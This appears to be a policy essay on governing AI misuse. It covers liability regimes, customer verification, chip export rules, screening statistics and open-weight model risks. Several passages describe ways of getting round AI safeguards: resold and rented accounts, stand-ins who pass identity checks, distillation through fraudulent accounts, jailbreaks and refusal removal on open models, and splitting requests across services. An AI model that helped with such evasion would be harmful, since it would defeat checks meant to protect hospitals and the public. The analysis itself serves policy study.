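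Europe's new Product Liability Directive could have a bigger effect on lawsuits. It covers products put on the market after 9 December 2026 and treats software, including AI, as a product. A manufacturer is liable for injury from a defective product even if it took care. Courts can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect or a causal link where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. But only individuals can claim, so a hospital couldn't recover its own losses under the directive. The European Commission also proposed a law to make negligence claims over AI easier to prove, but abandoned it in 2025.

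### Federal bills and the Anthropic draft

Congress has considered both widening and narrowing developers' liability. In 2025 Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley proposed a federal right to sue over defective AI systems. A bill from Senator Cynthia Lummis would instead protect developers from civil suits over AI tools that doctors, lawyers and other professionals use with clients, provided the developer published specified information about the model. The professional would remain responsible for using the tool properly.

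The main safety bill is the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July 2026. LawAI, a legal think tank, called an earlier draft the best attempt yet at a federal framework but advised against passing it. LawAI wanted the bill to include stronger federal powers and override less state law.

On 16 October Politico published a competing draft that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that the draft would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would also have to come from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control, and the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court.

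Independent evaluators would check the developers' models and report any imminent risk within 72 hours. The developer could pay them, as long as the fee didn't depend on the result. Hashim (2026) objected in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that the evaluators would need no licence and could certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of LawAI expected them to compete by offering the cheapest and least bothersome audits. Credit-rating agencies, whose fees come from the companies they rate, had a similar conflict of interest before the 2008 financial crisis.

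Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, noted that the court would have to weigh the harm of blocking a model but not the harm of leaving it available. Hashim also reported that the draft would stop state courts and legislatures from suspending a model over catastrophic risk. But he said its provisions on company security and on models that escape containment were better than the FRONTIER Act's.

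Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, promised to revise the preemption wording in the company's draft bill. In a statement reproduced in Mowshowitz (2026), *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, he said that the draft preserved state common law on liability and that its risk threshold did not absolve companies. If so, victims could still sue for damages. Cimino also argued that the power to halt a model needs protection against abuse. Mowshowitz replied that the government should be able to take down a dangerous model before arguing about it in court, because some AI disasters would be irreversible.

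Both sides were arguing about catastrophes. A criminal who used a model to attack a single hospital would probably do far less than $1 billion in damage, so the draft's power to block a model wouldn't apply. The hospital would have to rely on ordinary state law. Neither Stanciuc nor Hashim mentions a duty in either bill to verify customers.

### Know-your-customer rules for cloud computing

The United States came closer to such a duty with cloud computing, the rental of computers over the internet. In January 2021, President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to propose identity checks on foreign customers, because hackers were renting American servers and abandoning them before investigators could catch up. President Biden added AI to the plan in October 2023.

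The Bureau of Industry and Security's proposal, *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), would have required cloud companies to verify their foreign customers' identities and ensure that their foreign resellers did the same. The companies would also have had to report any foreign customer training a large AI model that could help with cyberattacks. At the time, cloud companies had no common standard for identifying customers and normally asked for little more than an email address and a payment method.

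Some commenters on the plan argued that capable hackers would get around the identity checks, and most wanted the government to consider the cost. A rule that covers only foreigners also gives hackers a reason to pose as Americans, because a company has to find out who is foreign before it knows whom to check.

The proposal would have exempted cloud companies with an approved programme for deterring abuse. No final rule appears to have followed. Digital Policy Alert's *User Identification Requirement in Rule to Implement AI Executive Order* lists no step after the consultation closed on 29 April 2024. Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, but his own 2021 order remained.

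### The November 2026 chip rule

A separate effort concerns Chinese companies that can't buy advanced American chips but can rent them in other countries. The law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* explains that since 2009 the Commerce Department had not treated providing computing power over the internet as an export. Its licensing rules therefore covered shipping chips to China but not letting users in China access the same chips remotely.

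The House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 in January 2026 to let the department regulate remote access. The bill was in a Senate committee in March, according to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026). A milder bill followed in June. It would let cloud companies report suspected misuse voluntarily, according to *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026).

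The department then acted without either bill. Under a rule that took effect on 19 November, exporters need a licence if they know that advanced chips will go into a data centre that provides significant computing power to companies headquartered in China or certain other countries. The rule also covers companies whose ultimate parent is based there, such as a Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports that data centres already serving such customers must obtain a licence within 90 days to continue.

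The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its calculations. An Nvidia H100 chip, launched in 2022, scores roughly 15,800, so about 760 of them would reach the threshold. A chatbot subscriber would fall far below it.

This rule gives data centres a strong reason to find out who owns their largest customers, though it isn't a general know-your-customer rule. American export law counts deliberately ignoring the obvious as knowledge, as drug law does for pharmacists. However, the rule depends on where a customer's parent company is based, not on what the customer is doing. A supplier may need a licence to serve a Chinese firm designing medicines, but renting the same chips to an American fraudster would not trigger the rule.

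### A verified tester attacks a hospital

An invented case makes the choice between liability rules easier to follow. An AI developer approves a small security firm with good references and valid certificates to use a less restricted model. One weekend, a tester at the firm uses the model to break into a hospital that has never hired her and demands a ransom. The hospital refuses to pay, and its recovery costs $40 million.

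The tester has savings of $200,000. Her employer has $1 million of insurance, which might pay if the firm supervised her badly. The hospital can therefore recover at most $1.2 million from them, and has to decide whether to sue the developer for the other $38.8 million.

| Rule | If the developer took proper care | If the developer ignored warnings in its logs | What the hospital must prove against the developer |
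|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence | Hospital bears the $38.8 million | Developer pays | Lack of reasonable care, and causation |
| Strict liability | Developer pays | Developer pays | Causation |
| Safe harbour | Hospital bears the $38.8 million | Developer loses its protection and negligence applies | A broken condition, then negligence |

Liability for negligence depends on whether the developer took reasonable care. In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand suggested that skipping a precaution is negligent if its cost (B) is less than the probability of harm (P) multiplied by the size of the loss (L).

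The developer could have required proof that the hospital had agreed to the test. Suppose this check cost $2 million a year and cut the annual chance of such an attack from 10 per cent to 4 per cent, preventing an average of $2.4 million in losses a year. Under Hand's formula, skipping the check would be negligent, but it would not be if the check cost $3 million. Juries rarely have figures this precise, and nobody has reliable probabilities for AI misuse.

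The hospital's claim could also fail because American courts often reject negligence claims for purely financial losses. Another person's crime can relieve the developer of responsibility if it was unforeseeable, but that would be hard to argue for a developer that created a restricted tier because it expected criminals to want the model.

Strict liability makes the developer pay for harm however careful it was. American courts have long applied it to blasting, so a demolition company pays for a neighbour's cracked walls even if it followed every safety rule. In a 2024 paper, the legal scholar Gabriel Weil argued for extending this approach to dangerous AI. But the blasting rule applies to the company that sets off the explosives, and not normally to the shop that sold them. A developer whose model only wrote the code for an attack looks more like the shop. If the model carried out the attack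 from the developer's own servers, the developer would be much more like the demolition company.

A safe harbour protects a developer from liability if it meets conditions set in advance. Congress gave the gun industry similar protection in 2005. It blocked most lawsuits over crimes committed with guns, with exceptions for sellers who knowingly break the law or supply someone they should know is dangerous. With a safe harbour, an AI developer would know what it had to do, and a court could dismiss a weak case early. But the developer would have less reason to do more than the conditions require.

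The conditions should cover monitoring, prompt suspension and proof of permission for live attacks, as well as vetting. If they covered only vetting, the developer in this case would be protected even if it had ignored alarms all weekend, because the tester's certificates were genuine.

### Proving that the model made a difference

The developer could argue that a trained tester would have broken into the hospital without the model's help. Strict liability doesn't remove this problem, since the hospital still has to show that the model contributed to the attack. A safe harbour helps only the developer, by ending some cases before a court considers whether the model contributed.

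The evidence is better than in most disputes about books or websites, because the logs may record which parts of the attack the model wrote or carried out. But the developer holds the logs, so courts could follow the European directive and order disclosure, and could presume that the model contributed if the developer hadn't kept the records it was supposed to. This approach would work under negligence or strict liability. It would need an exception for customers with a legitimate agreement that the developer won't store their data, or developers would stop offering such agreements.

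### When the culprit cannot pay

Any rule that relies on the user to pay is most open to the objection that culprits can't. Strict liability answers that objection best, at least for a loss of $40 million, because the developer has to pay even if it was careful. Negligence helps victims only if the developer was careless, and under a safe harbour they get nothing from a developer that was careful.

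Even strict liability has a limit, because a big enough disaster could bankrupt the developer. In the American nuclear industry, each reactor operator must buy private insurance, currently $500 million per site, and all operators contribute to a shared pool if an accident costs more. This gives them a reason to watch each other's safety. Leading AI developers could set up a similar pool, though they would have to agree on how much each should contribute.

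### Would fear of lawsuits cause more refusals?

Evidence from medicine suggests that the worry about liability causing excessive caution is justified. Michael Frakes and Jonathan Gruber studied American military hospitals, where active-duty patients couldn't sue for malpractice. In a 2019 paper they estimated that this immunity reduced spending on inpatient care by about 5 per cent, with no measurable harm to patients. Doctors who feared lawsuits were apparently providing treatment of little benefit. An AI developer can protect itself more easily by refusing the request.

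Whether strict liability makes refusals worse depends largely on the cost per user. If the developer has 10,000 verified users and expects one $40 million attack every five years, the average cost is $8 million a year, or $800 per user. A bank's security team would hardly notice that charge, but a volunteer who maintains free software might give up her access. The developer might close the programme if it thought the true risk was ten times higher.

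Under a negligence rule, a developer that doesn't know what a jury will consider reasonable may refuse anything doubtful, just as pharmacists do when nobody tells them how to resolve a red flag. Of the three approaches, a clear safe harbour best avoids this problem, but it helps the hospital least.

US vaccine policy may offer a way to protect producers while compensating victims. In the mid-1980s, lawsuits over the whooping cough vaccine drove most American manufacturers out of the market. Congress responded in 1986 with a fund that compensates people for certain injuries without requiring them to prove fault. The fund has paid out more than $5 billion, financed by a tax of 75 cents per dose for each disease the vaccine prevents.

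For vetted AI programmes, a safe harbour with a similar fund is probably the most practical choice. A developer that met all the conditions would pay a levy instead of facing the hospital's lawsuit, and one that broke them would pay the levy and still face the lawsuit. The levy could depend on the developer's revenue, so that volunteers didn't have to pay $800 each. The conditions could also include a working appeals process, because a refused researcher rarely has a legal claim, so the threat of lawsuits gives the developer no reason to listen to her.

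## What fails at internet scale

NASTF's key-code registry has fewer than 11,000 participants, while OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026. Some checks that work for a small trade fail at that size because even a tiny error rate affects millions of people. Others fail because an AI customer can take her questions to another company, download a model that nobody can switch off, or pay someone else to show a passport.

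### One malicious user in a million

Nobody knows how many users intend serious harm, so these figures are only illustrative. If the share is one in a million, a service with 1.2 billion users has 1,200 malicious ones. Suppose its operator has an excellent check that catches 99 per cent of them and wrongly flags 1 per cent of everyone else. The check finds 1,188 malicious users and misses 12. It also flags about 12 million innocent people, so only about one flagged user in 10,000 is malicious.

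Statisticians call this a base-rate problem. When what you are looking for is very rare, false alarms far outnumber real cases. A more sensitive check would hardly help, because it could catch at most 12 more malicious users and would still flag the 12 million innocent ones. To flag equal numbers of innocent and malicious users, the operator would have to cut the false-alarm rate from one in a hundred to about one in a million.

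The operator could have staff review the flags. At five minutes each, 12 million reviews would take a million hours, or about 550 people working full-time for a year. A company with a billion users could probably afford that. But five minutes isn't long enough to tell a crime novelist from a poisoner, and users keep asking questions after the first check. Wybitul estimates that 0.85 per cent of queries would trigger a credential check. If each of the billion users sent one query a day, that would be 8.5 million checks daily.

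The best reply is that no sensible operator would rely on a single check. Anyone flagged by the first check could then face a second, equally accurate one, and then a third.

| Checks passed through | Malicious users still flagged | Innocent users still flagged |
|---|---|---|
| One | 1,188 | About 12 million |
| Two | 1,176 | About 120,000 |
| Three | 1,164 | About 1,200 |

This would almost solve the problem if the checks' mistakes were independent, as assumed in the table, but they usually aren't. If the first filter flags a toxicologist's questions, the second will probably flag them for the same reason.

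Screening everyone is reasonable only when the consequences of a flag are mild and easy to reverse. If the operator refuses one answer, the toxicologist loses a few minutes. But if it closes her account or calls the police, even the 120,000 false alarms left after two checks would be far too many.

### Fifty thousand applicants

In another example with invented figures, a restricted tier has 50,000 applicants, of whom 1 per cent are malicious. The developer's check correctly classifies 95 per cent of malicious applicants and 95 per cent of legitimate ones.

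| | Malicious | Honest |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 500 | 49,500 |
| Admitted | 25 | 47,025 |
| Turned away | 475 | 2,475 |

This check is less accurate than the first one, but its results are much more useful because about one in six of the people it turns away is malicious. That rate is higher because the share of malicious people in the group is 10,000 times higher than in the first example. The true share may not be 1 per cent, but would-be hackers are probably more common among people who apply for a hacking model than among people who want everyday help, such as a recipe.

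There are also few enough cases for people to handle. Spending two hours on each of the 2,950 rejected applications would take staff 5,900 hours, or a little over three full-time jobs for a year. Applicants, unlike ordinary users, have also agreed to provide evidence. An honest applicant who is rejected can usually keep using the ordinary model while she appeals.

The 25 malicious people who get in are more worrying than ordinary users because they now have a model that refuses less. A stricter check would admit fewer of them but would probably turn away more honest applicants. The developer therefore has to keep looking for misuse after admission.

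### Rented identities and resold accounts

Both examples assume that the developer knows who it is checking. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) gives reasons to doubt this. In February the company accused three Chinese AI developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to copy Claude's abilities, collecting more than 16 million exchanges to train their own models. Training one model on another's answers is called distillation, and it is normal when a company uses its own models.

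According to Anthropic, one reseller network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once, and new accounts replaced those Anthropic banned. The company competes with the three developers it accused and supports restrictions on chip exports to China, which the accusation helps to justify. Outsiders can't check most of its evidence, though it said industry partners had in some cases seen the same actors on their own platforms.

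Other accounts also describe a large resale market. IANS's *Underground market for Anthropic’s Claude surges in China to circumvent blockage* (2026) reported in October that brokers were selling access in China, where the service is officially blocked. *Покупатели серого доступа к Claude принесли Anthropic до $2,3 млрд* (2026), in the Russian business newspaper Vedomosti, put Anthropic's revenue from grey-market buyers at up to $2.3 billion. If that is even roughly right, the company has a financial incentive to keep accounts it is supposed to close, even if it closes them diligently.

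Identity checks seem to have made this access more expensive without ending it. Antipov (2026), in *Российский IT спасают мигранты со строек. Без них Claude не открывается*, reported that Russian middlemen charged 4,000 to 5,000 roubles to have someone from a permitted country pass the check. Antipov (2026), in *Паспортный контроль Claude породил странный бизнес*, reported that Chinese sellers have turned to synthetic documents and front account holders.

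Better document checks may expose a forgery, but not a paid stand-in with a genuine passport. OpenAI requires Daybreak Blue members to use a physical security key, which protects an account from thieves but can't stop its owner from renting it out.

Most grey-market customers probably want ordinary help with programming or writing. They buy from resellers because Anthropic blocks everyone in their country, regardless of intended use. But someone a developer has banned for misuse can buy from the same resellers. A broad geographic block therefore sends customers to resellers who also weaken the narrower checks on dangerous use.

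Anthropic has responded by tightening verification for educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, the routes fraudsters had exploited most. It has also built tools to detect coordinated activity across many accounts, and shares technical warning signs with other AI companies, cloud providers and the authorities. The results are hard to judge, because reports of a growing resale market came several months after these measures.

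Vetted tiers have a better defence because they can ask for evidence that a hired stand-in can't easily provide. The stand-in can show a passport, but would struggle to produce an accreditation, a client who will answer the telephone and a login that a real employer controls. The developer could also repeat the identity check without warning, so a reseller would have to keep the stand-in available. None of this would stop a genuine member from misusing their own access, as Peter Williams did at Trenchant.

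### Harmless questions in many places

A shared sales log could not stop pseudoephedrine buyers who split a purchase among several people, each of whom stayed below the legal limit. Someone can do much the same with AI models by spreading harmless-looking requests across many accounts or several companies.

The copying campaigns are the best-documented example. The 16 million exchanges averaged about 670 per account, which a busy programmer could easily reach. Many of the requests would have looked innocent individually, such as Anthropic's example of a prompt that asks for careful data analysis. The company recognised the pattern when variations of such a prompt arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts. It detected MiniMax's campaign, which involved more than 13 million exchanges, before MiniMax had released the model it was training.

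But copying a model is probably the easiest kind of splitting to detect, because it takes an enormous number of requests. Someone planning one attack might need only a dozen answers. If he put four questions to each of three companies, no company would see an unusual volume or more than a third of the questions. Investigators pieced together Matthew Livelsberger's questions only after the Las Vegas explosion, even though he had asked them all on one service.

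A shared list of customers removed for misuse wouldn't help here, because no company has removed this person yet. Pooling users' conversations across companies to search for matching fragments would reduce privacy and make the base-rate problem even worse, since billions of innocent questions could be combined into something that looks like part of a plot.

Still, splitting a project takes skill. The person has to know which questions to ask, notice when an answer is wrong, and fit the pieces together. People who can do this were already more dangerous than most, and they need the model less. Refusing the complete request can stop someone who wouldn't know how to divide it. This protection will weaken if other tools take over more of the planning.

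Checks on DNA orders and on live attacks also help when someone splits a dangerous task across several models, because they apply where the pieces have to come together.

### Borders

Most credentials and penalties apply in only one country. An American court can imprison a security tester in Ohio, but it can do little about a reseller abroad whose government has no interest in the case. Illegal online pharmacies have relied on the same weakness for years. Even an honest applicant may have trouble if the country that licensed her has no public register, or has one the developer doesn't trust.

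Some developers deal with this by refusing whole countries. When Anthropic published its account in February, it did not offer commercial access to Claude in China, or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries elsewhere. This rule is hard to enforce because a sign-up form doesn't show who ultimately owns a company. It also prevents a careful security team at a hospital in Shanghai from applying. The team can use a Chinese open-weight model instead, and then no American developer sees its requests.

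Governments can still pressure middlemen. Feldman (2026) argues in *Inside the Black Market for America’s Artificial Intelligence* that Washington already has the tools to go after resellers who illegally sell China access to American models. Resellers have to receive money and rent computers, so banks and cloud companies could make their business harder. However, sanctions are better suited to a known broker such as Operation Zero than to many small sellers who can quickly change their names.

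International professional bodies may offer a partial solution for honest applicants. For example, Anthropic accepts membership of an international association of incident-response teams as evidence for its Red Team tier. An association can expel members wherever they live, although it can't fine or imprison them.

### Models that nobody can switch off

In August 2026 the Chinese company Z.ai, also known as Zhipu AI, released an open-weight model called GLM-5.3 that can write working exploits. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai held back the weights for two weeks while vetted security partners evaluated the model. Z.ai then published them under the MIT licence, which lets almost anyone use and alter the model. The vetting period gave a few partners some notice, but Z.ai could not control the model once the weights were public.

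Users of an open-weight model can also remove any refusals built into it, according to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI). In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report getting past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64 and 100 per cent of the time in simulated tests. The same techniques failed against Claude models with safeguards. Anthropic, which sells Claude, published this research, but AISI had also found that safeguards barely hindered its tests of earlier open models.

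How long a restriction lasts therefore depends on how far open models trail the restricted ones. AISI tested GLM-5.2, the previous version, on 70 short hacking tasks, and it matched closed models released four months earlier. On simulated networks, where a model has to carry out a long attack by itself, it got about as far as a closed model released nearly seven months earlier. One of these attacks had 32 steps and would take a human expert an estimated 20 hours. The networks had no active defenders, so the results don't show how the model would fare against an alert security team.

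On a combined index of hacking ability from the research group Epoch AI, GLM-5.3 scored about where the best closed models had been six to seven months earlier (Lee and Barry, 2026, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). Epoch AI puts the average lag in general ability since January 2026 at four months. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, gave more recent figures for two individual models on 3 December.

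| Source | What it measured | Open-weight model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | Short hacking tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| AISI | Simulated network attacks | GLM-5.2 | Nearly 7 months |
| Lee and Barry | Combined hacking index | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | General ability | Best available since January 2026 | 4 months on average |
| Raschka | General ability | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days |
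| Raschka | General ability | Amazon Ergo | 177 days |

The best current estimate for hacking is therefore a lag of about four to seven months, probably towards the longer end for GLM-5.3. AISI measured a lag of six to ten months through most of 2025. Lee and Barry's later figure doesn't show that the lag has widened again, because they used a different method.

These sources also disagree somewhat about what GLM-5.3 can do. Fasano and colleagues compare it to Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April. But six to seven months before GLM-5.3's release was January or February, before Mythos Preview was public. Both assessments could be right if GLM-5.3 is unusually good at building exploits but weaker at the other skills in the index.

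There is much less evidence for biology. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) cites a test that OpenAI ran before releasing an open-weight model in August 2025. The test covered practical laboratory knowledge and troubleshooting relevant to biological risks. The open model scored only 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's leading closed model, and the best models came within five points of the company's estimate for human experts.

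A small difference in scores can't be read directly as a lag in months, and one test from August 2025 is weak evidence about today's models. Nobody appears to have published a current estimate of the lag in biology comparable to those for hacking.

### What a few months are worth

A head start helps defenders only if it lasts long enough for them to fix the flaws they find. In another invented example, defenders find a flaw in a million devices on the first day of the head start. They take two months to write the fix, and then each month half of the users who still lack it install it.

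| Head start | Time left for installing the fix | Devices still exposed at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Two weeks | None | 1,000,000 |
| Four months | Two months | 250,000 |
| Seven months | Five months | About 31,000 |

Waiting seven months instead of four cuts the number of exposed devices to an eighth. Z.ai's two-week delay achieves nothing in this example, though it might be enough for a service whose owner can repair it centrally in a day. Real users are less orderly than the example assumes, and some hospital equipment may never get an update. Defenders also won't find every flaw on the first day.

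Publishing a fix can help attackers, because it shows them where the flaw was. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) describe giving the AI model GLM-5.3 security fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet delivered to Firefox users. The model produced a working exploit for each of the six versions they tested, for about $1,000 in computing each. Setting up the experiment had cost over $100,000, and similar attempts on Google Chrome failed.

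Software makers can respond by keeping fixes private until release and releasing them faster. Both browsers now issue weekly updates, but Ament and colleagues warn that even this may be too slow. A head start is worth much less if defenders use it to find thousands of flaws but publish the fixes weeks before users get them.

Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, has doubted that the delay was worth much. Some weeks after GLM-5.3 came out, he wrote that the world would have been more or less fine if Mythos Preview had been an open-weight model in April. After "Black October", a run of critical flaws in widely used software, he largely stood by his view in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026), but admitted he was nervous about it and no longer sure that "fine" was the right word.

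The quiet weeks after GLM-5.3's release are weaker evidence against the delay than he first thought. Defenders had been using Mythos Preview for over four months by then, so their repairs may partly explain the calm. The flaws made public in October don't settle the question either. Many became public because someone reported them, and a rise in reports can mean that defenders are finding more flaws.

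Open models help defenders too. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a breach. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argued that a system able to stop one attack can fend off millions more. Papadatos, a critic, replied that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, while a hospital can't.

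A long run on AISI's simulated networks cost about $85 with Anthropic's comparable models, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although DeepSeek's model did not get as far. Lower prices help volunteers who maintain free software and can't get into a vetted programme, but they also help thieves.

A few months' delay may not be enough time to prepare in biology, because defenses such as DNA screening take longer to put in place. If open models trail closed ones in biology by about as much as they do in hacking, a capability restricted today would be openly available several months before the American screening policy takes full effect in October 2027.

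### The 2023 arguments against licensing

Two essays from 2023 predicted much of this. Both opposed licences for companies that build the most powerful models, which are different from licences for people who use them.

In *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) argued that falling costs would defeat any licensing scheme. The cost of training an image-recognition model to the same standard had fallen 44-fold between 2012 and 2019, halving about every 15 months. They estimated that Falcon, then one of the best open models, would cost less than $1 million to train. A government would therefore need increasingly intrusive surveillance of data centres, and would gain "a few years" at most. They also argued that licences would meanwhile concentrate power in a handful of companies, and that a flaw in one company's model could affect thousands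 of products built on it.

Howard (2023), in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, worried that restricting access to AI models would concentrate power. Someone with the full model can alter it and use it for anything, while the public gets a restricted service. Howard predicted a world of "haves" and "have-nots", in which the excluded would train their own models or steal existing ones, because weights are numbers that cost almost nothing to copy. He wanted governments to regulate harmful uses and protect sensitive equipment, but leave model development alone.

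The United States did not adopt the licences that Narayanan and Kapoor opposed, so later events have tested their arguments only indirectly. Their argument about the limits of containment looks right. OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily restricted their best hacking models, and similar abilities were openly available within months. A compulsory scheme might have delayed this for longer, but only if it had also bound developers in China.

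The expected concentration has partly happened without any licence. OpenAI limits GPT-6 Cyber to defenders it trusts, and Anthropic decides who may use its equivalent. But people without access have done better than Howard feared. An independent researcher whom both companies reject can download a model perhaps half a year behind, and can study and alter it in ways that paying customers of a hosted model can't.

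His prediction that people would find ways around the restrictions also holds up fairly well. The developers that Anthropic accused in February had allegedly copied its model's answers rather than its weights. This method is slower and gives an imperfect result, but it still let them acquire some of the model's abilities without permission.

Howard anticipated later policy most clearly on equipment. He suggested that if people could use a benchtop DNA printer to make a dangerous pathogen, securing the printers would be a smaller and less invasive task than policing every computer. The American policy of November 2026 applies this idea to new machines that federally funded laboratories buy.

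His reassurance that "we have time" looks much weaker now. He cited a forecast that put the chance of transformative artificial general intelligence by 2043 below 1 per cent. Only three years later, an open-weight model could break into a fully updated browser for about $1,000. He also expected broad access to make everyone safer, but so far it has helped both attackers and defenders, and nobody has shown which side has gained more.

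The essays are less persuasive against vetting the users of a hosted model. A developer can vet its own customers without surveying the world's data centres or waiting for its rivals to agree. Narayanan and Kapoor treated a few years' delay as too small a benefit to justify a very intrusive system, but an application form is much less intrusive, so even a few months' delay can justify it if defenders use the time to get their repairs installed.
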